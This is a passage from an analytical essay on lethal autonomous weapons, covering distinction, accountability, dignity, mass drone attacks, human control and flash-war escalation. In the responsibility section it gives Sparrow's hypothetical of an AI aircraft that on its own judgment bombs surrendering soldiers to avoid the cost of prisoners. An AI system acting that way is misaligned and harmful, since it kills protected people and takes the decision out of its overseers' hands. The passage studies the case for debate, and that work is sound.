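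Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics, gave several reasons for his doubts. Cameras and infrared sensors could show that something was human but not much else. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that a computer could apply, since the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Machines also lacked the general knowledge of battle that soldiers use to fill such gaps. He noted that the Harpy munition can identify an enemy radar but cannot distinguish one on an anti-aircraft post from one on the roof of a school.

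The part about sensors is now the most outdated. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in a security journal, reports that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that some existing platforms recognise gestures such as raised hands. But recognition software still makes mistakes that people do not. Russell told the Lords that researchers can alter a picture of a school bus in ways people cannot see, so that software classifies it as an ostrich. They have also made software classify a plastic turtle as a rifle. An enemy could use such tricks to hide a tank from a drone, or to make the drone mistake a school bus for a tank.

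Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, points out that surrender is harder for a machine to recognise than a tank, which has a distinctive shape. To recognise surrender, the machine must perceive what people are doing and interpret signals that vary with the circumstances. He distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which have little time to act independently between release and impact, from those on a long one. People have little chance to surrender to a missile that lands seconds after launch, but they may have time to surrender to a drone that hunts for an hour, so the drone's failure to recognise a white flag matters more.

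A machine would also have to judge proportionality. Suppose the bus pulls up beside an enemy tank that is still fighting. Software could choose a smaller warhead or wait for the bus to move, which Sharkey calls the easy proportionality problem. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all if the bus stays. That depends on what the tank is about to do, how the wider battle is going and how much the children's lives should count against a military advantage. Sharkey holds that only an accountable commander should make that decision. Russell adds that it would be hard even to test whether a machine could make it, because the test situations would have to represent everything the machine might meet in war.

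Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier, when real soldiers are frightened, angry and tired. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

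Arkin argues that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. A nervous soldier might shoot at the approaching vehicle, while a drone could fly closer to look for the flag, even if it was lost as a result. A robot could also combine data from many sensors faster than a person, and avoid fitting new evidence to an existing belief, as people tend to do under stress. Arkin thinks this tendency contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If machines saved civilian lives in this way, there might even be a moral duty to use them.

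His evidence supports the claim about soldiers much better than the claim about machines. The survey covers beatings, damage to property and attitudes. It doesn't measure how often people misidentify targets or compare people with robots. Sharkey also points out that Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks, relies on other systems to identify civilians, and nobody had built those systems. Arkin concedes much of this in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He describes his prototype as baby steps tested in simulation, says that recognizing wounded or surrendering people is still an unsolved problem, and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He expects machines to surpass soldiers in narrow situations first, "but not soon and not easily."

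*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* raises a separate legal objection that does not depend on future progress, which is that the duty of distinction applies to attacks and not to weapons. A bomb cannot tell civilians from combatants, yet a commander can use it lawfully by choosing where it falls. In the article's example, an enemy headquarters contains up to ten civilians and is important enough to justify as many as twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside, while an autonomous drone would probably kill three to five civilians because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephones for pistols. Since the law requires an attacker to minimise civilian deaths, the article concludes that the commander must choose the drone.

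The same article notes that a soldier must express surrender clearly, and that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. A pilot flying at high speed is not required to notice a surrender that an infantryman in the same trench would see. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, similarly argues that a commander can judge proportionality in advance, based on what is known at launch.

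The headquarters case is persuasive because the commander has chosen a particular building. In the square example, the commander has chosen only a category, an area and a time limit, and so, as the ICRC (2026) stresses, cannot determine in advance what the weapon will strike. A bus travelling at 50 km/h crosses the square in twelve minutes, so the commander can learn little from a check for civilians at launch about who will be there in the last half of the hour. Russell also argues that a commander who launches a weapon knowing it is indiscriminate has not made an honest mistake.

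Both sides' reasoning more readily supports limits on particular uses than a total ban. The commander could reasonably predict what the drone would encounter in a ten-minute search of an empty stretch of desert, but not in an hour over roads that school buses use.

### Responsibility

Sparrow's 2007 argument starts from the premise that justice in war requires someone to be able to answer for each death, since otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. Relatives are entitled to know who killed a person and why, and courts cannot punish war crimes if they cannot identify a culprit. Accidents may leave no one to answer for some deaths, but Sparrow thinks it wrong to use a weapon that, by its nature, typically does so.

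He imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyers about the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices they neither intended nor could predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for the acts of grown children.
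- **The commander.** Orders influence such a machine without determining what it does. Blaming the officer would mean punishing a person for a decision made by something else.
- **The machine.** Punishment requires someone who can suffer in a way that others find morally significant. If a machine could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anybody.

Sparrow compares these machines with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody is held responsible, or to the officer who takes the blame.

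This argument applies to fewer weapons than campaigners sometimes suggest. Sparrow was writing about machines that form their own aims and revise their beliefs. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. The drone over the square follows a fixed list of targets. If it hits the bus, investigators can ask whether the commander knew its error rate, knew about the road and could have set a shorter search.

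Defenders of the weapons think existing law covers the harder cases too. Arkin holds that a human must always bear responsibility for a robot's use, as with any other weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a weapon carries out a process that a person started and does not itself act in the legal sense, so any breach must trace back to that person's choices. Two legal doctrines could also apply. Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. State responsibility requires a state to make reparation for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty.

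Neither doctrine fits Sparrow's case exactly. Command responsibility presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one, so a court would need to find the commander at fault for launching it. That is easier if the machine was known to be unreliable than if it had an excellent record and did something terrible that nobody could have foreseen. State responsibility still applies in the latter case, and the state could compensate the families of the children on the bus, but nobody would go to prison and compensation may do little to deter the next commander.

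Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint about fairness, because that person has volunteered. It would also give them a strong reason to restrict where the weapons go. But they would still lack control over the machines, and a society might reasonably hesitate to imprison someone for an event that no care could have prevented.

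Sharkey has the more practical worry that, after a disaster, the commander can blame the programmer, the manufacturer or the official who approved the weapon, and any of them can claim that the enemy tampered with it. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement with two other campaign groups, still lists the erosion of accountability among the dangers of these weapons. But conventional attacks also leave deaths unpunished. A member of the Lords committee recalled a drone strike on a wedding in Afghanistan that led to no prosecution, because the legal threshold for prosecution was a war crime. Autonomous weapons would widen this gap in accountability, and states could narrow it by changing the law. ICRAC proposed such a change in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, where it describes its demand for a personally responsible human as a new principle and does not claim to derive it from existing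 law.

### Dignity

Suppose now the drone ignores the bus, spares the surrendering crew and destroys another armoured vehicle whose crew are fighting. It has obeyed the law, but critics who appeal to dignity believe it has wronged the people inside.

The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, are closely associated with this view. Asaro's article in *New technologies and warfare*, an issue of the ICRC's journal, has the phrase "the dehumanization of lethal decision-making" in its title. The argument is that even an enemy has a claim to respect, which requires whoever kills him to understand that he is a human being and to judge that his death is necessary. A machine understands neither life nor death and only compares sensor readings with a profile, so if it makes the choice, he dies without anyone having considered whether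 he should.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* asks whether the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" can allow machines to take over decisions to kill. Both phrases come from the Martens Clause, a provision of international humanitarian law that protects people in cases no treaty covers. Some evidence about the public conscience comes from a poll, cited by Russell, in which 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries supported a ban. Russell also quotes Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, who told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. The poll suggests that many people object to machines making these decisions, and Selva's testimony shows that the objection also exists within the military, but a widely shared intuition can be mistaken.

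The obvious objection is that using ordinary weapons shows no more respect. Gunners who shell a wood do not know who is in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow later developed his own argument from respect, and *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, contends that the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

Artillery is a better example for this objection than mines, because Sparrow had already condemned mines for the same reason. He argued in 2007 that when an army lays anti-personnel mines, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. If respect means considering each victim as an individual, most shelling lacks it, and so does much of modern war.

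Critics can avoid that conclusion by requiring only that a person decide on the particular attack, at its place and time, in light of what is happening there. Gunners who fire at troops they believe to be in the wood would meet this requirement, but the commander of the drone would not, because he decided before the vehicle arrived. This requirement is easier to defend, but it also makes the moral difference between the weapons smaller, since an officer who orders a barrage for the following morning has decided in advance too.

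Much then depends on how to weigh dignity against lives. If the drone would kill two civilians in an operation where soldiers would kill five, Arkin would use the drone. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow replies that Arkin relies on a controversial moral theory in which results largely determine what is right. But anyone who rejects the drone to protect dignity has to justify three more deaths, and the people who would die might not put dignity first. The disagreement is about ethics, so better sensors would not resolve it. Letting machines attack only objects would reduce the problem but not remove it, because armoured vehicles have people inside.

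### Killing on a large scale

Russell believes the debate about accuracy has distracted both sides from a greater danger. Once weapons no longer need pilots, one person can launch as many as they can afford, perhaps a million at once.

A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, which Russell says is enough to kill a person at close range. He imagines each one costing as little as a landmine, about £6, so a million would cost £6 million. They could spread through arms markets as assault rifles have, with roughly 100 million AK-47s already outside government hands. Their owners could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity and leave buildings intact. An attack could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any line as obvious as a nuclear explosion. Russell concludes that states should ban small anti-personnel weapons in their own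 interest, as President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 after scientists warned that they would become cheap and widespread.

In the example, this danger would come from changing the target list. One drone that targets armoured vehicles threatens a few crews. Ten thousand small drones sent over the same square with "adult man" as the target could kill the men of a whole town.

Physical limits make the most extreme version less plausible. Russell suggests that a shipping container could hold a million of these drones. A forty-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each drone would have to fit in a cube four centimetres across, with no room left for packing or launch equipment. Drones that small carry small batteries and can fly for only minutes, so someone has to bring them close to their victims. Wind pushes them off course, and walls and closed windows stop many of them.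 Defenders can use nets, guns and microwave weapons. The price also seems too low for a machine with a camera, a computer and four motors.

These limits reduce the danger but do not remove it. If defences and weather stopped 90 per cent of a million drones, 100,000 would still get through. At £100 each instead of £6, a million drones would cost £100 million, which many states could afford. Most towns have no air defence, and the people in greatest danger of massacre often live where the government is weak or is itself the attacker.

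Russell also argues that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, because an attacker can send three instead of one. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. But drones with the same software tend to fail together, since a decoy that fools one will probably fool all three. Defences that exploit a shared weakness would therefore work much better against a swarm than this calculation implies.

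Russell told the Lords that a small group converting civilian drones would gain little from autonomy, because human pilots would do better at that scale for now. The danger comes from mass production, which he thinks a group like Islamic State could not have hidden under a ban. So the weapons of a future massacre would most likely come from a state's factories, whether that state used them or sold them. Nobody has yet carried out such an attack, and Russell presents the million-drone shipment as speculation. The case for caution is that the possible harm is large and the weapons would be hard to recover once in circulation.

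The argument also supports a narrower ban than the other arguments do. Russell took part in discussions of a minimum size and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, which would rule out small anti-personnel drones but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. He considers this better than nothing, but is concerned that it would in practice mean accepting the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

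### If the machine made no mistakes

Better engineering could eventually resolve much of the argument about compliance. A flawless drone would recognise a bus however it was painted, and would hold fire when it saw a white flag. Judgements of proportionality are different, because a machine can be flawless only where there is a correct answer, and two conscientious commanders might disagree about whether to strike a tank beside the bus. The drone would have to apply a threshold that somebody had chosen earlier, perhaps without any particular strike in mind.

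Sparrow's responsibility gap would also matter less, because it arises when a machine commits a wrong that no person intended, and a flawless machine would commit none. A commander who could predict exactly what the drone would do could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it caused. Sparrow might not be fully satisfied, since he observes that a child assassin could be more reliable than a bomb and still not be under the sender's control. Until machines are flawless, though, progress could make the problem worse, because more capable systems would make more of their own choices and their rare errors would be harder to foresee.

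Fewer mistakes by machines would not weaken the objection from dignity for anyone who accepts its premises, because it never depended on mistakes. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make a related argument that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects their argument and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Testing a weapon's performance could not show which side is right.

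The danger of mass killing would grow, because better recognition would also help an attacker find everyone of a chosen age or ethnic group. Software that refused unlawful orders would prevent this only if the weapons' owners left it in place. Arkin himself notes that armed forces may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders, and a government planning a massacre would have a strong reason to remove the software.

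## What human control requires, and how speed defeats it

Most answers to these objections rely on people keeping control over the use of force, a principle almost every government claims to accept. Even Russia, which opposes new rules on autonomous weapons, told a United Nations meeting in September 2026 that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, though it wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Governments disagree about what a person must be able to do to have control. Meeting any serious standard also takes time, and a fast missile or a long list of targets may not leave enough.

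### Rival wordings

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It means that a person has the knowledge, time and power to determine how force is used. "Meaningful" matters because people can take part in an attack without controlling it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) borrows the example of an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The operator is in the loop but has no basis for refusing to push it.

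The United States prefers the term "judgement" to "control". Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". A person exercises judgement when deciding, but control also requires that the decision keep affecting what the weapon does. A commander who studies the map, launches a drone and then loses contact with it has used judgement but has little control over the rest of the flight. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith describes a state of mind, so an officer who sincerely trusted a faulty weapon might meet that standard.

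The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When the phrase was used earlier, Human Rights Watch (2025) called it a concept related to meaningful human control. The word "context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary, so a gun pointed at an empty sea might need less supervision than a drone over a town. It does not specify when the person must act. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

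In the last week of the talks the phrase became "control and human judgment". A United Nations transcript shows why delegations cared about the change. Israel had objected to the old word order because, read as a single concept, it suggests that a person controls the weapon continuously while it operates. In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment. Britain welcomed this because it regards human control as one of a broader set of controls that keep a weapon lawful. Greece accepted the change because other words in the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that a reference to "indirect" control would let human involvement become remote or procedural. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey later stated that the words do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

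The adopted report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But negotiators deleted its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An operator who cannot predict or explain what a weapon does can hardly judge when to let it attack. The chair told the September meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That requirement partly overlaps with the deleted references but is vaguer.

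### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, tried to define control precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They start from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions, even if all those actions have causes, provided they can guide them by reasons. A driver who would have braked for a pedestrian is in control of the car in this sense, but one having a seizure is not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to actions people perform through machines, and propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

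Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. In the earlier example of a drone searching a square for armoured vehicles, the commander wants to destroy enemy armour but spare anyone who surrenders. If a crew raises a white flag and the drone attacks anyway, it has obeyed the order to search but failed to track the commander's reasons. Breaking off the attack would track those reasons, even with nobody watching.

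Tracing requires that investigators can follow the outcome back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system and could understand both what it was capable of and their own responsibility for it. Suppose the drone's programmers knew that it misread one white flag in five but didn't know where the army would send it, while the commander knew the place but not the error rate. Several people contributed to the deaths of the surrendering crew, but none understood enough to answer for them.

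On this account, an army can keep control without a person approving each attack, and such approval does not guarantee control. Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, whose views the two philosophers describe, reject the first claim and think a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can build the relevant reasons into a machine beforehand. Software still recognises surrender badly, so a drone that hunts for an hour near people would probably fail the tracking condition today.

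Neither condition has a threshold, so it is hard for an inspector to fail a weapon on either. Four narrower conditions are easier to test, and a person has meaningful control only if all four are met.

- **Information:** the operator can see enough to tell a lawful target from something that resembles it. Testers can mix real targets with lookalikes and count the mistakes.
- **Time:** the operator can finish a proper check before the decision is due. Testers can measure how long a careful check takes and compare that with the time available in combat.
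- **Competence:** the operator knows where the machine fails and how often. Testers can ask operators to predict its errors, then compare their answers with its record.
- **Power to stop:** an order to stop reaches the weapon before it strikes, and the operator has the authority to give one. Testers can call a halt at random moments in an exercise.

Time affects the other three, because an operator needs it to read the information, apply the training and send the order.

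### Decision time

Decision time is the interval between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can work. For a missile flying straight at a ship, it is

decision time = (detection range − last useful intercept range) ÷ closing speed

Suppose the ship's radar first detects a missile at 25 km, the crew must engage it by the time it is 5 km away, and it approaches at 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. The crew has about 29 seconds to engage it (20,000 m ÷ 700 m/s). A 25 km detection range is realistic for a missile that skims the waves. Because of the curve of the Earth, a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot see an object flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 km away.

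Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Threat | Detected at | Engage by | Closing speed | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 5 km | 700 m/s | 29 seconds |
| Missile twice as fast | 25 km | 5 km | 1,400 m/s | 14 seconds |
| First missile, seen by a radar aircraft | 100 km | 5 km | 700 m/s | 2 minutes 16 seconds |
| Slow attack drone | 25 km | 5 km | 50 m/s | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

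The crew has only part of these 29 seconds to think. An interceptor flying at 1,000 metres per second needs five seconds to meet the first missile at 5 km. If the radar takes another four seconds to confirm that the echo is real, 20 seconds are left. One officer who has to judge four missiles arriving together then has five seconds for each. The same formula, with larger numbers, applies to a leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons after a warning of attack.

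Ireland had proposed that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. In the last week of the GGE, Singapore replied that threats in air defence arrive within seconds, when a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. The arithmetic supports Singapore on fast missiles, but it doesn't justify a general exemption for air defence, because a single slow drone leaves nearly seven minutes, which is long enough to look at it and ask whose it is. Rules that relax supervision because of speed would be better if they specified a decision time rather than a type of mission.

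Attackers rarely have to decide this quickly. The commander of a hunting drone has no incoming missile forcing him to strike within half a minute, and he can often wait for a better look. When attackers do run short of time, it is usually because they have too many targets to check.

### Review capacity

The time available for each target is the number of reviewers, multiplied by the time they have, divided by the number of targets. If ten reviewers are on duty around the clock, they can spend 14.4 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day. They would have less than five minutes per target in a single eight-hour shift, and 36 seconds if they had to finish in an hour. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, an army needs 250 reviewers to get through 1,000 targets in an hour.

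Press reports suggest that American forces are interested in rates like these. Antena 3, a Romanian news outlet relaying the Guardian, reports that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. It adds that, according to journalists' investigations, the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. These figures are close to the daily and hourly calculations above. But the hourly figure is a reported aim and does not show that any headquarters has reached it. A targeting decision can also be a decision to reject a target, and planners may have checked many of the first day's targets long before the war. Outsiders cannot tell how long each check took without knowing how many people reviewed the targets.

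*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines battlefield data and helps to identify targets. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but review decisions, and there were 1,000 an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The software speeds up the search for targets much more than it speeds up a person's reading of the evidence, so an army that uses it to cut staff also loses the people who could have checked its output.

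Lavender is one of the programs that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. In 2024, +972 Magazine, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that staff spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that pace, six people could approve about 1,000 names in an hour. The Israeli army denied that Lavender identifies militants and told the Guardian that its analysts must examine each target independently.

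Kahn and colleagues side partly with the army. They cite later Washington Post reporting, call the account of seconds-long checks "likely incorrect", and attribute how Lavender was used to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The army has not published the records that could settle the matter. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision was the confidence threshold, which commanders chose before any reviewer saw a name. A longer review would help only if reviewers were allowed to apply a stricter standard than their commanders had.

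### Supervisors who trust too much or too little

Even with enough time, people can supervise badly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries with human crews shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing the two crew of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Each accident began with a machine error, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed.

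Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence should lead to a different choice. The Patriot accidents are a standard example, although the word "bias" puts too much blame on individuals. A crew that follows its unit's normal practice and has no independent picture of the sky may have no good reason to doubt the machine. It lacks two of the four conditions, information and competence, and telling it to be more sceptical would not provide them.

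The USS Vincennes shows the opposite failure, in which people reject sound machine advice. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The US Navy's investigation found, more narrowly, that Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft with a transponder signal consistent with an airliner, while crew members reported a descending fighter. They misread the system during a gun battle with Iranian boats, with only minutes to decide. A rule giving people more authority over machines would not have saved the airliner.

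Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then completed ten scored rounds with partly hidden aircraft and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst, whether the adviser had completed extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

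Participants switched their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a small amount of knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than a quarter of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent of the time for those with a perfect practice score.

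Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, since changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. The task was also hard for the public. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how often trained operators defer when they shouldn't.

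Kahn and colleagues addressed some of this in May 2025 by running the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated participants aged 25 or younger from the original survey. They also analysed good and bad advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against the guide. After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 18 per cent for the survey participants. If 100 of a program's 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers who behaved like the cadets would abandon a correct answer about eight times.

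Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. In one comparison, they switched their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the advice came from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent when the source was still in training, whether it was an AI or a person. The public hardly distinguished between well-tested sources and those still in training. Giving more weight to better-tested advice is roughly what the competence condition requires of an operator, so the result suggests that military education may help. The study cannot isolate the effect of education, because the cadets were volunteers who already knew more about AI, performed much better at the task and took the test three years after the public did.

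The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, and they seem to have included many rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer. They describe limiting the analysis to cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials they report nearly equal the total number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent, or about 519). The same counting would make automation bias look rarer than it is in both groups, because some people who received wrong advice had already given the wrong answer.

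A larger gap is that the experiment tested how people respond to advice, as an officer does when approving targets, rather than how they supervise an autonomous weapon. Someone on the loop typically errs by missing the moment when the weapon goes wrong, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such errors of omission. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. So people may supervise a more reliable weapon less well, because after seeing a thousand correct engagements they have little reason to expect an error in the next one.

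Design can offset some of this. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective measures make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently, while oversimplified or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The experiment used one such measure by making participants commit to their own answer before they saw the advice. A targeting headquarters could do the same by having officers assess the evidence before the software shows its conclusion. But independent verification takes time, which the software is mainly used to save.

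### Control in advance

Many governments reply that people can exercise control before an attack instead of during it, by deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what. Israel told the GGE that people exercise judgement through system design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without supervising every stage. The ICRC wants much stricter rules than Israel does, but agrees on the principle. It said that under IHL people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but do not necessarily need direct control over the weapon.

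The December 2025 draft turned this into a list of measures, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person's involvement, including through machine learning during the mission. People should be able to deactivate it in good time, or it should destroy or disable itself. Self-destruction or self-disabling matters where jamming cuts the radio link, because a timer can trigger it without one.

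Such limits can greatly reduce the chance that civilians enter the search area. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the commander's square at random, averaging three an hour. The chance that none enters during a one-hour search is only about 5 per cent. For a ten-minute search it is about 61 per cent, and choosing an area with half the traffic raises it to 78 per cent. Advance control is also why a ship's crew can reasonably leave a gun like Phalanx in automatic mode with 29 seconds or less to react. The crew may have had hours to check that no friendly aircraft or airliners were due in that part of the sky. If control before activation did not count, nobody could lawfully use such a gun to defend a ship against a fast missile.

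But limits on target types work only if the weapon identifies those types correctly. The Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were defending a known area against a known kind of threat, but they misclassified the aircraft as that threat. A tighter list of permitted targets would not have helped, because the Patriots would still have misclassified the aircraft.

Limits set in advance also depend on a forecast, which can turn out wrong if an enemy crew surrenders, a ceasefire begins, or a bus takes an unusual road. Shorter missions make these events less likely but don't rule them out, so either the weapon must still detect the change or a person must be able to stop it. An opponent can also make the forecast wrong on purpose. Once enemy troops learn that the drones attack anything shaped like a tank for an hour after launch, they can put decoys near civilians or wait for the hour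 to end. New Zealand had a related concern about the wording in September 2026. It wanted the duty to comply with the law to continue during the attack, not end once someone had decided the attack would be lawful.

The ICRC pointed out that the draft's limits set no maximum area or time, so a commander could satisfy the wording with a limit of one street for five minutes or a whole district for a day. The ICRC also objected to presenting the limits as optional, while Canada said it did not regard them as cumulative obligations.

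Control in advance also takes time, which runs short in the same way. A planner who chooses the area, checks the roads and sets the timer for one drone may do it well. Ten planners who must approve 1,000 such missions in an hour again have only 36 seconds for each, this time to review maps instead of targets. Errors also add up across missions. If each drone makes three attacks and gets one attack in 20 wrong, a single mission produces 0.15 wrongful strikes on average, which a commander might accept. A thousand missions produce about 150. A lawyer could read the draft's reference to "the scale of the operation" as a limit on that total, but the text explicitly limits only what each weapon does by itself and gives no figure for how many weapons one commander may launch.

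## How machines answering machines could escalate a conflict

A commander's preset limits apply only to the commander's own weapons. If the enemy also uses autonomous weapons, each attack changes what the enemy's software detects, and its response changes the situation again. Every weapon on both sides could stay within its limits while the fighting grew beyond what either government wanted.

### What a flash war is

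A flash war is rapid, unintended escalation in which automated systems react to one another. For example, two rival navies might patrol the same strait with armed drones that return fire automatically. If one drone mistakes a flare for a missile launch and shoots, the other navy's drones shoot back. The first navy's ships detect several launches and send up more drones, and a minute later both fleets are losing ships, although nobody on either side decided to fight a battle.

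A mistaken first shot is an accident, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. It becomes a flash war only if automatic responses escalate the fighting, and in 2003 the victims' own side had no reason to retaliate. Deliberate escalation differs from a flash war because someone intends it. An admiral who sinks a second ship to frighten the enemy government has escalated deliberately, even if his missiles choose their own targets. An arms race takes years and need not involve a shot, though it may supply the drones for a later flash war.

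CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this danger and a slower one, in which defence planners rely on recommendations from software that they cannot inspect and that may fail in unfamiliar conditions. People still give the orders in that case, but the software influences what they believe the enemy is doing.

No flash war is on record. The evidence about whether one could happen comes from simple models, financial markets and wargames.

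### A feedback model

The following model is an illustration and not a forecast. Call one round of fire from each side a full exchange, and let each exchange multiply the level of force by *g*. For the force to grow by a factor of *K* takes

number of exchanges = ln *K* ÷ ln *g*

rounded up to a whole number. If *g* is 1.5, growth by a factor of 100 takes 12 exchanges. At five seconds each, that is one minute. If officers on both sides confer for a while before they reply, so that each exchange lasts ten minutes, it takes two hours.

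| *g* | Exchanges to grow a hundredfold | At 5 seconds each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 35 seconds | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 1.5 | 12 | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| 1.2 | 26 | 2 minutes 10 seconds | 4 hours 20 minutes |
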